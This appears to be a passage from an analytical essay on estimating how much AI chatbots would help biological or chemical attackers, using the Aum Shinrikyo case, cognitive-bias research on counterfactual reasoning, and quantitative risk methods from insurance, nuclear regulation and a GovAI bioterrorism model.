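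Paskov and colleagues include participants' expectations among their nine problems. There is no placebo for a chatbot, so participants know whether they have one and may try harder or give up sooner. In a real plot, expectations would be part of the effect, because someone who believes AI makes the task possible may attempt it for that reason alone. Trials can't measure this, since every participant has already agreed to attempt the task.

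### Real plots and the reverse question

Now that some suspects use chatbots, researchers can remove AI from a real case rather than add it to one. This is a much smaller change to history, and investigators may also recover conversations that show what the person asked and when.

To judge whether the chatbot made a difference in the alleged poison plot in Gujarat, a reader would also need to know whether the doctor asked it something important, received a correct answer that his search engines would not have given him, and acted on it.

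The chatbot could even have hindered the suspect, because someone who follows a wrong answer may do worse than someone who never asked. A failed plot involving AI is therefore compatible with positive, zero or negative uplift.

The bakers show why a list of successful cases wouldn't settle the question either. With a chatbot, 50 in 100 make a good loaf, and 40 of the same 100 would have managed with a search engine. If the chatbot never spoils a loaf that would otherwise have risen, ten of the 50 good loaves exist because of it. In general, the share of successes that depend on AI is

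1 − 1/U,

where U is the uplift ratio, in this case 1.25, which gives 20%. A newspaper could truthfully report 50 loaves baked with AI, but 40 of them would have existed anyway, and nobody could tell which 40 by looking at the bread. (If the chatbot also spoils some loaves, the share that depends on it is higher.)

Counting cases is also a weak method because chatbots are common. If 60% of adults use them, about 60% of suspects will probably have used them too, even if the chatbots were no help. A rise in police reports that mention AI may show only that suspects use chatbots about as much as everyone else does.

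AI companies can see conversations that never reach the police. On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published a report on five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). These are a company's findings about its own users, not conclusions by police or courts, and such research may have an innocent purpose.

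Five cases can't show who benefits most from AI. Anthropic found them by looking for worrying research, and scientists may simply ask more recognisable questions than beginners do. If the company blocked a conversation early, we also learn little about how far the person would have got with more help or with none. It is still interesting that the users were scientists. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about skilled people than about novices, partly because skilled people can do more with the help.

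### Would there be more attacks by now?

The broadest version of the principle implies that biological attacks should become more common worldwide if lack of knowledge was the main barrier and AI now supplies that knowledge. Transformer wrote in February 2026 that no real AI-enabled biological attack had yet happened.

Since these attacks were always rare, a few quiet years are less reassuring than they may seem. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the world would see one biological attack every five years on average without AI, and that attacks happen independently of each other. The chance of three years with no attack is then

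e^(−3 × 0.2) ≈ 55%.

If AI doubled the rate of incidents, the chance of three years without an incident would still be about 30%. If AI multiplied the rate by ten, that chance would be only about 0.2%. Three years without an incident would therefore be strong evidence against a tenfold increase but weak evidence against a doubling.

Safeguards make even this test hard to apply to past incidents. A period with few attacks could mean that AI gives attackers little help, or that companies have prevented them from getting it. The chatbot in a rewrite about 1995 usually has no safeguards, so few attacks in a world with safeguards wouldn't refute the claim that an unrestricted chatbot would have helped Aum.

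## Why can a rewrite persuade more than its evidence allows?

Few people who read that a cult with a chatbot might have killed thousands will look up a laboratory trial. They will mostly judge the claim by whether the story makes sense. Psychologists have studied this kind of judgement since the 1970s, and their experiments show several ways a story can seem more probable than it is. The experiments discussed here did not involve AI, so applying them to rewrites requires some inference. They give as much reason to distrust a reassuring story as a frightening one.

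### The cases that come to mind

Writers can only rewrite a case they have thought of. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment in which people estimated how many seven-letter words of a certain form they would find in four pages of a novel. One group estimated the number ending in "ing", and another the number with "n" as the sixth letter. Every word of the first kind is also of the second kind, so the second number can't be smaller. Yet the median estimates were 13.4 for the first kind and 4.7 for the second. Words ending in "ing" are easier to think of, and people apparently took that as a sign that they were more common.

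Aum is also easy to recall because it had a guru, a fortune and a nerve agent, and scholars have written about it for three decades. Hardly anyone rewrites the dozens of ricin plots that ended in crude preparations, though they may be better evidence of what a typical plotter lacks.

Some failures are famous because they came close to something worse, and this can bias an estimate even if every rewrite is correct. Suppose 100 groups fail. Ten of them lacked only one thing that AI could have supplied, and the other 90 had several problems. AI would have rescued five of the ten and none of the 90. A writer who studies only the ten will find that AI would have rescued 50% of failed groups, but the figure for all 100 is 5%.

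Aum's biological programmes had many problems, so they seem to belong with the 90. Its nerve-agent attack is more plausibly one of the ten.

Sceptics choose memorable cases too, such as a rich cult that spent years on biological weapons and harmed nobody with them. Anyone who collects such stories of incompetence will tend to underestimate what an unremarkable, well-organised group could do.

### Knowing how it ended

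Someone rewriting an incident has to explain why a group failed, already knowing that it did. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; a reprint of a 1975 paper) tested how knowing an outcome affects judgement. Participants read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, then estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. On average, people who didn't know the result put the probability of a British victory at 33.8%, compared with 57.2% among those who had read that the British won.

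Other groups read that the war had ended differently, and they too found the outcome they had read about more likely. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. The reported outcome seemed more probable in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The ending also changed which facts people thought mattered. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point relevance scale, people who believed the British had won rated this fact 5.78, while people who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11.

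Hindsight may distort accounts of Aum in a similar way. Because its biological programmes failed, Endo's training in the wrong specialty and Asahara's hierarchy look decisive. If the programmes had succeeded, people might have credited the money and the loyal workforce, and called the hierarchy discipline. Hindsight makes the failure look inevitable, which favours the sceptics, but it also makes the causes look obvious, so a writer may conclude that a chatbot would have spotted them.

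People find it hard to set aside what they know about an outcome. When Fischhoff told people to answer as if they didn't know what had happened, knowing the outcome still raised their estimates by 9.2 points on average. People who rewrite incidents attempt much the same thing when they imagine what a past group would have asked an AI system.

Hindsight can affect predictions too. *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (Slovic and Fischhoff, 1977) reports an experiment in which people who knew the result of a first trial were more confident that later trials would repeat it than people who had only imagined the same result. This is a reason to be cautious about inferring from Aum's failure that the next group will fail.

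Attempts to repeat the original experiments have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment about ignoring the outcome with 890 people and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. It also confirmed the effect on predictions, with 608 people and a difference of 0.40. But *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) tried the first of these experiments with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, and the effect across all its comparisons was only 0.12. An online atlas of replications lists one success and two failures for Fischhoff's 1975 paper. Hindsight bias probably does affect judgements about past attacks, but we should not treat 10.8 points as its usual size.

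### Why writers change the attackers

Once writers have explained an incident, they decide what to change. *The Simulation Heuristic* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1981) suggests that people answer "what if" questions by running a kind of simulation in their heads. The more easily they can reach an outcome, the more probable they think it is.

Their best-known example involves two men who share a car to the airport, get stuck in traffic and arrive 30 minutes after their flights were due to leave. One man's flight left on time. The other's was delayed and left five minutes before they arrived. Asked who would be more upset, 96% of students chose the second man. Both men had expected to miss their flights and both did, but it is easier to imagine making up five minutes than 30.

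Transformer's suggestion that Aum might not have "fumbled" its release of the nerve agent is persuasive in a similar way. The cult had the weapon and was in the subway, so a much worse attack seems to have required only a small change. But picturing the cult doing better is easier than establishing the facts about the release that determine whether a small change would have been enough.

In another experiment, students read about a man who died when a drugged teenager drove a truck into his car. They completed the sentence "If only..." as his family might have. In one version the man had taken an unusual route home, and in the other he had left work unusually early. Thirty-three students changed the route first when the route was unusual, compared with only eight when the departure time was. Students preferred to replace something unusual with something normal. Nobody wrote that he would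 have lived if he had reached the junction a few seconds earlier.

The students' answers also depended on whose point of view they took. After reading more about the teenager, 68% of those who answered for his relatives removed him from the scene, usually by keeping the car keys from him. Only 28% of those who answered for the victim's family mentioned him.

Writers on AI risk are interested in attackers and their tools, so they naturally change those when they rewrite an incident. Someone interested in policing might ask what would have happened if scientists had promptly tested the anthrax samples that police took in 1993. That change requires no new technology, and it might have exposed the cult's weapons work before either nerve-agent attack. This rewrite is missing from the AI literature because writers there are asking a different question, but a reader who sees only rewrites about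 AI could easily get the impression that the attackers' tools mattered most.

### Adding a cause

The most famous experiment by Tversky and Kahneman is about an imaginary woman called Linda. She is 31, outspoken and very bright, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In symbols,

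P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

But 85% of the students chose it, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. Even among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made it in a version of the test that used a rating scale.

Professional analysts also rated a detailed scenario as more probable than a broader event that included it. In July 1982, 115 people at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts, estimated the probability of events in the following year. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% to a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Another group gave 0.47% to a Russian invasion of Poland together with a suspension of relations. In a similar test, students gave 2.2% to a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America, but 3.1% to an earthquake in California that caused such a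 flood.

A further experiment by Tversky and Kahneman shows why this matters for rewrites. Students read about a Mr F., chosen at random from a health survey. They were asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55, and 58% wrongly chose the second. When the second option was instead that Mr F. had had a heart attack and an unrelated Mr G. was over 55, only 29% chose it. People made the mistake twice as often when the extra detail helped to explain the outcome.

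"The group had AI" is a detail of this kind. A reader may doubt that a small cult will kill thousands of people, but find it easier to believe that one will use AI to make up for its lack of expertise and then kill thousands. The second event is less probable because it is one of many ways the first could happen. The forum post *Conjunction Fallacy* extends this warning to futurists who add a lot of detail to their predictions.

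Rewrites don't have to commit the conjunction fallacy, because most of them make a conditional claim. The probability that a group succeeds if it has AI can be higher than its overall probability of success. But Tversky and Kahneman argue that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together, and that the first judgement then influences the second. A reader can correctly accept that AI would help a group like Aum, yet overestimate the risk of an attack because they never considered how likely such a group is to exist, want these weapons and use AI to get them.

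A causal detail can also make a sceptical story more persuasive. "The group would have failed even with AI, because its leader would have ignored the chatbot" sounds more convincing than "the group would have failed even with AI", but it is less likely to be true because the group could have failed for other reasons.

Tversky and Kahneman also found that people make this mistake much less often when they think in numbers of cases rather than probabilities. If we picture 100 cults, it is harder to believe that more of them will use AI to kill thousands than will kill thousands by any means.

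### Doubling a small chance

Readers of a detailed story can also overlook how many things have to go right. Kahneman and Tversky suspected, from informal observation, that how plausible a scenario seems depends much more on its weakest link than on the number of links. But its actual probability depends heavily on the number of links, which is why Lebow has a criterion for long chains.

A plan with five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of working, has about a 3% chance of success. If AI makes one step certain, four uncertain ones remain, and the chance rises to about 6%.

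If AI doubles a plan's chance of success from 1 in 32 to 1 in 16, the plan will still fail 15 times out of 16. Writers can truthfully report either the doubling or the likely failure, depending on whether they are alarmed or sceptical.

A rewrite usually mentions only one of the five steps. The author explains that the group failed there, then has AI solve the problem. Readers never hear about the other four steps, so they can't see that the plan could still fail at one of them. AI would have to make four of the five steps certain for success to become as likely as failure.

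People make a similar mistake about ordinary plans. Kahneman and Tversky note that it is sensible at every point to expect the next step to go well, but there may be so many possible causes of failure that one of them is likely to occur. A plan with 20 independent ways to fail, each with a 5% chance, will fail 64% of the time.

### When multiplying makes a risk look too small

Multiplying does not always give the more realistic answer. The 3% assumes that the steps are independent and that the group gets only one try at each. If either assumption is false, the calculation can make a serious risk look negligible.

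Real groups differ in ability, and an able group is likely to do well at many steps. Suppose half of all groups are capable and have a 90% chance at each step, while the other half are hopeless and have a 10% chance. Someone who looks at one step at a time will still see an average success rate of 50%. But the chance that a randomly chosen group completes all five steps is

½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ ≈ 30%,

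about ten times the earlier answer. Nearly all the successes come from the capable half.

Retries matter even more. If the steps are independent and a group can try each one up to three times, its chance of completing each step rises from 50% to 87.5%, and its chance of completing all five is about 51%.

| Assumption about the five steps | Success without AI | Success if AI makes one step certain | Uplift ratio |
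|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, one try each | 3% | 6% | 2 |
| Linked by the group's ability, one try each | 30% | 33% | 1.1 |
| Independent, up to three tries each | 51% | 59% | 1.1 |

The last column is a problem for both sceptical and alarmed writers. A sceptic who treats the barriers as independent and multiplies the chances of passing each one gets a reassuringly low chance of attack, but also the highest uplift ratio. An alarmed writer may object that determined groups can try again, and is right that this makes the danger greater. But a group that can try again depends less on AI's help with any one step.

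If AI instead helped with everything and made the hopeless groups as good as the capable ones, success in the linked case would rise from 30% to 59%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether a rewrite gives the group an answer to one question or a competent adviser throughout. Most published rewrites about Aum describe something closer to a single answer.

Aum fits neither set of assumptions neatly. Its biological problems were partly linked, since the same few people did most of the work, and it did keep trying for years. But each retry took time and money and gave neighbours and police another chance to notice something. Assigning a probability to each obstacle on Bleek's list and multiplying them would give a tiny answer, and it would depend heavily on how many obstacles were on the list. Ten obstacles, each with a 50% chance of being overcome, give a chance of success of about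 0.1%. Describing the same work as five obstacles at 50% would give a figure 32 times as high.

Sceptics can also underestimate risk by judging one story at a time. Kahneman and Tversky expect people who rely on scenarios to favour outcomes with one plausible route and to underrate outcomes with many unlikely routes. If there were 50 independent routes to a disaster, each with a 1% chance, a sceptic could fairly dismiss each one as improbable, yet the chance of at least one happening would be 39%. Showing that one rewrite is far-fetched is therefore little evidence about the total risk.

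### Experts and their theories

Knowledge of the subject doesn't reliably protect people from these mistakes. Tversky and Kahneman gave practising doctors a description of a patient and a list of possible symptoms. On average, 91% of the doctors thought the patient was more likely to have both an unlikely symptom and a typical one than to have the unlikely symptom at all. When the researchers explained the error to another group of doctors who had made it, most seemed surprised and dismayed.

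Experts on politics also have theories to defend. In *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), Philip Tetlock, who drew up the six criteria with Belkin, studied how such experts respond to "close-call" counterfactuals, or claims that history almost turned out differently. Experts tended to reject a close call if it implied that an event they could explain had nearly not happened, but they were more receptive to close calls that excused their own failed forecasts. An expert who had predicted that the Soviet Communist Party would stay in power could point out that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 nearly succeeded.

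"Aum almost killed thousands" is a close-call counterfactual. It supports the view that terrorists are held back by a few missing facts, and challenges the view that mass-casualty weapons are beyond private groups. People who hold these opposing views may therefore disagree about how close Aum came mainly because they already disagree about terrorism. Future events may not settle the matter, because an alarmed expert can say that an attack nearly happened even if none did, and a sceptic can dismiss an actual attack as a fluke.

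In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Tetlock and Lebow tested what happens when experts think hard about alternatives to past events. Specialists who believed strongly in general laws of politics, and who liked settled explanations, were again quicker to dismiss close calls. But imagining alternatives could also distort judgement in the other direction. Tetlock and Lebow asked experts how likely it had been that the Cuban missile crisis would end more violently than it did. Some first divided the violent endings into more specific ones, for example by whether the fighting stayed in the Caribbean and whether anyone used nuclear weapons. Dwelling on these possibilities raised the total probability they gave to a violent ending, although the set of possible endings was the same. Their probabilities could even add up to more than 100%.

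Suppose an expert thinks there was a 20% chance of a violent ending. If asked about four kinds of violent ending separately, the expert might give each 10%, because each seems possible and 10% feels low. The total would double to 40% even though the expert had learned nothing new about 1962.

The experts most open to alternative histories were also the most prone to this inflation. Open-mindedness helps people avoid treating the past as inevitable, but it also makes them more easily swayed by vivid scenarios. Anyone who deliberately searches for worse versions of past events therefore has particular reason to check the total.

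The same could happen to someone who dwells on an AI-assisted plot. Suppose a writer lists four ways a chatbot could have saved Aum's biological programme and gives each a 15% chance of having made the difference. That adds up to a 60% chance of success. If a sceptic lists four ways the programme would have failed anyway, at 20% each, the chance of failure comes to 80%. Each list may look reasonable alone, but together the chances of success and failure add up to 140%, when they should add up to 100%.

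## How can a past incident be turned into a number?

Like the writers who rewrite the Aum case, insurers and nuclear regulators imagine past events ending badly, but they often also calculate how likely the bad ending was. They can do this when they know how the thing they change normally behaves, as with tides, which follow a timetable, or pumps, which have maintenance records. AI researchers have borrowed from this kind of work, and their results range from a list of frightening possibilities to an annual probability.

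### Near misses in insurance

A downward counterfactual is a version of a past event with a worse outcome. An upward counterfactual has a better outcome, as when a student who failed an exam imagines having studied harder. Psychologists have found that people think of the upward kind much more often. Gordon Woo, who models disasters for the risk company RMS, wants insurers to imagine downward counterfactuals, because rare hazards leave few losses to study.

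Woo (2017), in *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis*, asks of each past event what changes would have pushed it towards disaster, and how likely they were. The answers form a table of losses the event could have caused, each with a probability. Combining many such tables gives a simple model of the hazard.

Some of the probabilities come almost directly from physics. *Reimagining history* (2017), a report that the London insurance market Lloyd's produced with RMS, describes a storm surge that reached Boston at low tide in February 2013 and had about a one in six chance of coinciding with high tide. In July 2012, a huge solar storm missed the Earth, but its source had pointed straight at us nine days earlier. That part of the sun takes about 25 days to rotate, so Lloyd's puts the chance of a hit at about 4%, or one day in 25.

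Others need a record of near misses. The Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat had not erupted since 1630, but it had gone through three periods of unrest in the century before it erupted in 1995. Woo uses the formula

P(eruption in a year) = (periods of unrest per year) × P(eruption | unrest)

and gets about 1%. Three periods in a century is 0.03 a year, so this answer implies that about one period of unrest in three should end in an eruption. Someone who counted only the eruption of 1630 would have estimated one in 365 years, or about 0.3%. Woo's figure would have been the better warning, though a single eruption can't confirm that 1% was right.

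There is less evidence for terrorism. Woo estimates that a 2006 plot to bring down as many as seven transatlantic airliners, which the authorities stopped, had about an 8% chance of success. The estimate comes from a model in which the security services trace suspects' contacts, and their chance of stopping a plot rises from 26% for one plotter to 95% for ten. Woo then allows for technical failure. These figures describe Western countries after 2001 and would be badly wrong for Japan in the early 1990s, where the police mostly left Aum alone.

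Woo also discusses a 1994 plan to crash a hijacked airliner into the Eiffel Tower. French commandos prevented the attack because an informant had revealed the plan. Woo estimates that the chance the informant would have failed was "at least 10%", but doesn't explain where the figure comes from. It is only an opinion, though it looks as exact as the one in six for the Boston tide.

### From near misses to a price

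An appendix to the Lloyd's report explains how insurers can get from near misses to a frequency of large losses. In simplified form, they multiply three quantities for each kind of near miss and add up the results:

(frequency of the near miss) × P(disaster | near miss) × P(large loss | disaster).

Suppose the bakers of a city leave an oven on overnight 200 times a year. If one in 50 of these mistakes starts a fire, and one in ten of those fires causes a large loss, the city should expect 200 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 0.4 large losses a year, or one every two and a half years. Insurers can make this estimate even if the city has never had such a loss.

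For terrorism, Lloyd's would calculate the second quantity, the counterfactual one, from how often the authorities stop plots, how often plots fail for technical reasons, and how likely different targets are. The method counts every near miss, including the many that were never likely to become disasters, so it doesn't exaggerate the risk the way a collection of the most alarming cases would.

Lloyd's recommends using the results to set prices, limit how much risk an insurer takes on and decide how much capital it needs. They are most useful where an insurer has only one or two past losses to go on. Where a full model already exists, Lloyd's treats them as a supplement that can be used to test the model or help explain a risk to a company's board.

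Lloyd's also shows that even 110 years of hurricanes can be unrepresentative of the underlying risk, so the history of one cult certainly can be too. It simulated 110 years of Atlantic hurricanes 1,000 times, using the same underlying risk each time. In 95% of the simulations, the average annual loss was between 69% and 142% of the true value. An average of 4.4 of the strongest storms reached land per simulation, but any number from one to ten was consistent with the model.

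Most of these examples change conditions that vary anyway, such as wind, tide or timing. Giving AI to a cult in 1995 is a different kind of change, because there is no data on how often cults had AI then. Woo's closest example replaces the cause of an accident. In 2005, a faulty gauge let a fuel tank overflow at Buncefield in England, which led to an explosion. Woo points out that a cyberattack could have disabled the gauge instead, and suggests that such an attack adds to the probability of failure, but doesn't estimate how much.

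One of the best-supported counterfactuals in the Lloyd's report is an upward one, meaning that it imagines a better outcome. In 2009, a pilot landed an airliner on the Hudson River after geese disabled its engines. Investigators used flight simulators to test whether the plane could have returned to LaGuardia airport, and all four attempts to reach the nearest runway succeeded. But the pilots in the simulator had to turn back almost immediately, and when the investigators added a 35-second delay, the simulated plane crashed. The simulator let them separate what the plane could do from what a pilot could have decided in time, but no comparable simulator exists for a cult.

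### The chance that a reactor would have failed

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has something like a simulator for reactors. In 1979, it set up a programme to study precursors, which are faults and incidents at American nuclear plants that could have led to severe core damage, in the NRC's words, "if additional failures had occurred". According to NRC (1999), analysts match the failures in a real event to accident sequences in a risk model, then calculate the probability that the event would have ended in core damage.

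The NRC does the calculation in one of two ways, depending on whether something set off an emergency. If something did, such as a loss of power, the result is the probability of core damage given that event and any equipment that failed with it. If the staff only discovered that equipment was faulty or unavailable, the result is the increase in the probability of core damage over the time the fault lasted. Either kind of event counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million.

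A bakery can illustrate both. Suppose an oven fire destroys the building only if the alarm and the sprinkler both fail. The alarm fails one time in 100 and the sprinkler one time in 20, independently of each other, so a fire normally has a one in 2,000 chance of destroying the building. If a fire breaks out on a day when the alarm is dead, the chance is one in 20, even if the sprinkler then works and the baker loses only a tray of rolls. If the alarm is dead for a month without a fire, and the chance of a fire in any month is one in 50, the fault has added

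1/50 × (1/20 − 1/2,000) ≈ 1/1,000

to the risk of losing the building.

The best-known published example is the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. The fire didn't damage the reactor core, but its calculated probability of doing so was above one in ten. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that only three of the 63,005 events and conditions evaluated between 1969 and 2005 exceeded that level.

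| Probability of core damage | Events and conditions above it, 1969–2005 |
|---|---|
| One in a million | 262 |
| One in 100,000 | 237 |
| One in 10,000 | 166 |
| One in 1,000 | 26 |
| One in 100 | 5 |
| One in 10 | 3 |

These calculations are possible because the plant model exists before the incident. It lists the safety systems, how each can fail and which combinations of failures would damage the core. Engineers can check the parts of the model against records, since plants test and use the same kinds of pump and valve many times. The NRC has also developed standardised models. Reyes reports their progress alongside the precursor results in *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*. An analyst studying an incident marks the equipment that failed and leaves everything else at its usual failure rate, so the analyst has little room to invent a story that suits a conclusion.

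The NRC also looks at unremarkable incidents, so its results don't depend on which incidents become famous. Plants submitted 165 event reports in 2024, and the staff screened out 141 and analysed the other 24 (Hunter, 2025, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*).

Even a good plant model can omit something important. Core damage is so rare that we can check the model's parts against experience much better than its final probability. Lloyd's notes that before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, experts thought the strongest credible earthquake in the region was about magnitude 8.2. The actual earthquake was magnitude 9, and its tsunami came over the plant's defences. A model based on the smaller earthquake would have given a precise probability of core damage that was far too low.

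A list of Aum's problems is much less complete than a plant model. Nobody knows how often each problem would have stopped a similar group, or whether solving one would have made another easier. The rewrite also adds a new component, the AI system, and the author wants to know how it affects the others. An engineer would test a new pump before adding it to the model. Uplift trials do test AI, but only on particular tasks.

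### Searching AI incidents for worse endings

*Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy, 2020) adapts Woo's idea to incidents that already involved AI. It proposes that an organisation monitoring AI first document real incidents, then imagine how they could have turned out worse. This avoids the anachronism of most rewrites, which add AI to incidents that happened without it.

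They get from incidents to downward counterfactuals in four steps:

1. Sort each incident by whether people caused the harm on purpose or by mistake, and whether the danger arose before or after the AI system went into use.
2. Group similar incidents into clusters.
3. Go through every incident and try, within a time limit, to think of a plausible version that reaches a chosen level of harm. Discard the incident if nobody can.
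4. Return the remaining incidents to their clusters, which become the subjects of short fictional scenarios.

Aliman and colleagues rate harm from 1, almost none, to 5, a threat to humanity's existence. They set the threshold at 4, which means that someone dies. A cluster of frauds, including one in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice and stole about $243,000, fell below the threshold, but a cluster on disinformation reached it. They imagined that AI-made evidence for a conspiracy theory could have moved a believer to kill, and they cited a real case in which a man fired a rifle in a pizzeria because of a false story. That case shows that people sometimes act on such stories, but not how often.

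This method only searches for bad outcomes. The scale measures how bad an outcome would be, and the researchers check its likelihood only by judging whether it is plausible. An incident can also drop out because nobody thought of a lethal version within the time limit. Eight clusters remained, but that number does not measure how much risk they pose.

Some of the imagined changes are large. One cluster covers security researchers who demonstrated possible misuses of AI to warn people. In the counterfactual version, Aliman and colleagues give these researchers malicious motives. They say a downward counterfactual permits this, and it is reasonable in a search for dangers. But it would be a poor basis for an estimate, because it replaces the people most likely to do the work with people who might never have done it.

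Aliman and colleagues write that the record of real incidents is not a means of predicting the future, partly because nobody can predict what people will discover. They add that the counterfactual analysis should not be presented as an "oracle tool". Its purpose is to prepare better policies. It can miss weaknesses, and people may never exploit the ones it finds.

### A model with past cases inside it

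*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, does estimate a probability. It combines many past cases with surveys, interviews and population data, whereas the NRC starts from one incident and asks how it could have ended.

| Practice | Starting point | Imagined change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woo and Lloyd's | Disasters and near misses | Conditions such as the tide, or the cause of an accident | Probabilities for some events, only a bad outcome for others |
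| NRC | Incidents and faults at real plants | Further equipment failures | Probability of core damage |
| Aliman and colleagues | Real AI incidents | Anything plausible that makes the incident lethal | List of bad outcomes |
| Righetti | Past plots and many other sources | Specified amounts of AI help | Annual probability of an epidemic, and expected deaths |

The report covers one kind of attack, in which a person or a group of up to five engineers a virus and causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Aum is outside this definition because too many of its members worked on weapons. The model multiplies six parameters to get expected deaths per year:

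A × L × O × R × E × D.

Righetti estimates the first four separately for biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else. The table gives his central values for the second group, first without the AI help and then with it.

| Parameter | Without AI help | With AI help | What past cases contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
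| A: people with the education and money | 20 million | 20 million | Nothing directly |
| L: share who could do the laboratory work | 1% | 11% | How long plotters keep trying |
| O: share of those who would overcome the practical obstacles | 26% | 26% | How often other plots succeed |
| R: share who would try in a given year | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million | How many past plotters might have wanted to |
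| E: chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | Little |
| D: deaths in such an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | The tolls of natural epidemics |

(Righetti's summary tables describe O as the share of people whom someone would catch or stop, but his text treats it as the share who succeed.)

Past cases matter most for R, the share of people who would try. A database lists 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, about half of whom seem to have had a science or engineering degree. Righetti's question about such cases is whether the person would plausibly have pursued an epidemic weapon if they could have. Rose Hadshar, who built a separate database for the project, judged that about two people with such degrees might have done so. Some plots never become public, which would make two too low, but engineering a virus is also a very specific aim,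 which would make it too high. Righetti assumes that these errors roughly cancel out. Two cases in about 200 million person-years gives

2 ÷ 200 million = 0.01 per million people per year.

The model therefore includes a small rewrite of the past. Someone has to judge what a real plotter would have wanted if more had been possible, and changing that judgement for one of the two people would halve the figure. The rewrite concerns only the person's aims, which is a narrower claim than saying that a plot would have succeeded, but it is still uncertain. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought that Aum and the Unabomber might have pursued viruses if modern biology had been more accessible, but as with Amodei's similar claim, the record doesn't show that difficulty was what stopped them.

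Besides the cases, Righetti considers the rate of publicly known attempts to assassinate American presidents, which is about 0.1 per million people per year, and estimates based on how many people hold extreme beliefs and how many act on them. He settles on 0.03, which is three times the value from past plots, and gives a range of 0.003 to 0.3.

The cases contribute less to L. Hadshar estimates that 5% to 45% of past plotters kept preparing for a year, depending on the kind of case. Righetti settles on 8%, measured among people who put in at least a month. Persistence matters because most of the novices who could succeed without AI would need a long time. He infers that AI would have to help people within three to six months to make a large difference, since most would give up after that.

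### What the model gives

Righetti's main scenario requires AI to raise by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who can complete a demanding virology protocol in a randomised trial. It also requires AI to help them write attack plans that expert judges rate 7 out of 9 on the scale RAND used. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no effect close to the first, but the trial was small and used different tasks.

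With this help and no new safeguards, the annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These death figures are averages over many possible years, most of which would have no attack and no deaths.

Righetti assumes the uplift and calculates what would follow from it, so his results don't show that AI gives people that much help. He learns something from past cases about who might try, but the ten percentage points come from a hypothetical trial. His work therefore can't supply the uplift figure needed to rewrite the Aum case.

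Righetti also doubles the share of biologists who could do the laboratory work, from 20% to 40%, because a system that helps novices would probably help experts too. He doubles R for science graduates because more people might try if success seemed more likely. The number of people capable of an attack rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold. The increase is smaller because most of the newly capable people are not biologists, and Righetti thinks biologists are much more likely than others to try.

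Righetti keeps the value of O the same, assuming that two effects of AI roughly cancel out. AI helps with planning, but it would also let less able novices succeed in the laboratory. The few who succeed without AI are unusually able, so they should also be good at overcoming practical obstacles.

Expected deaths rise most when more than one parameter changes. If only the laboratory success rate of science graduates rises to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If only the share of them willing to try rises to one per million, expected deaths stay below 33,000. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000. A rewrite of a past attack can't capture this effect, because everyone in it had already decided to attack.

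Righetti wants the results to help companies and governments decide whether safeguards are worth their cost. He concludes that the main scenario would count as severe harm under OpenAI's framework, but he also compares the risk with other public health priorities and recommends targeted protections rather than an overreaction.

### Why the ranges are so wide

| Estimate | Without the AI help | With the AI help |
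|---|---|---|
| Annual chance, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Annual chance, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Expected deaths per year, reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

Each of Righetti's simulations drew a value for every parameter from a range of possible values, and his ranges cover 90% of the simulations. The uncertainty grows as the model multiplies the parameters. The range for R alone spans a factor of 100. The reviewers' ranges typically spanned a factor of about 10 for the number of people, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths.

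Much of the uncertainty in Righetti's two ranges for the annual chance is common to both, so their overlap doesn't mean that the AI help might make no difference. If terrorists are rarer than Righetti thinks, both figures are too high, but the figure with AI help could still be about seven times the figure without it. The model is therefore more informative about how much the assumed help would multiply the risk than about how large the risk is.

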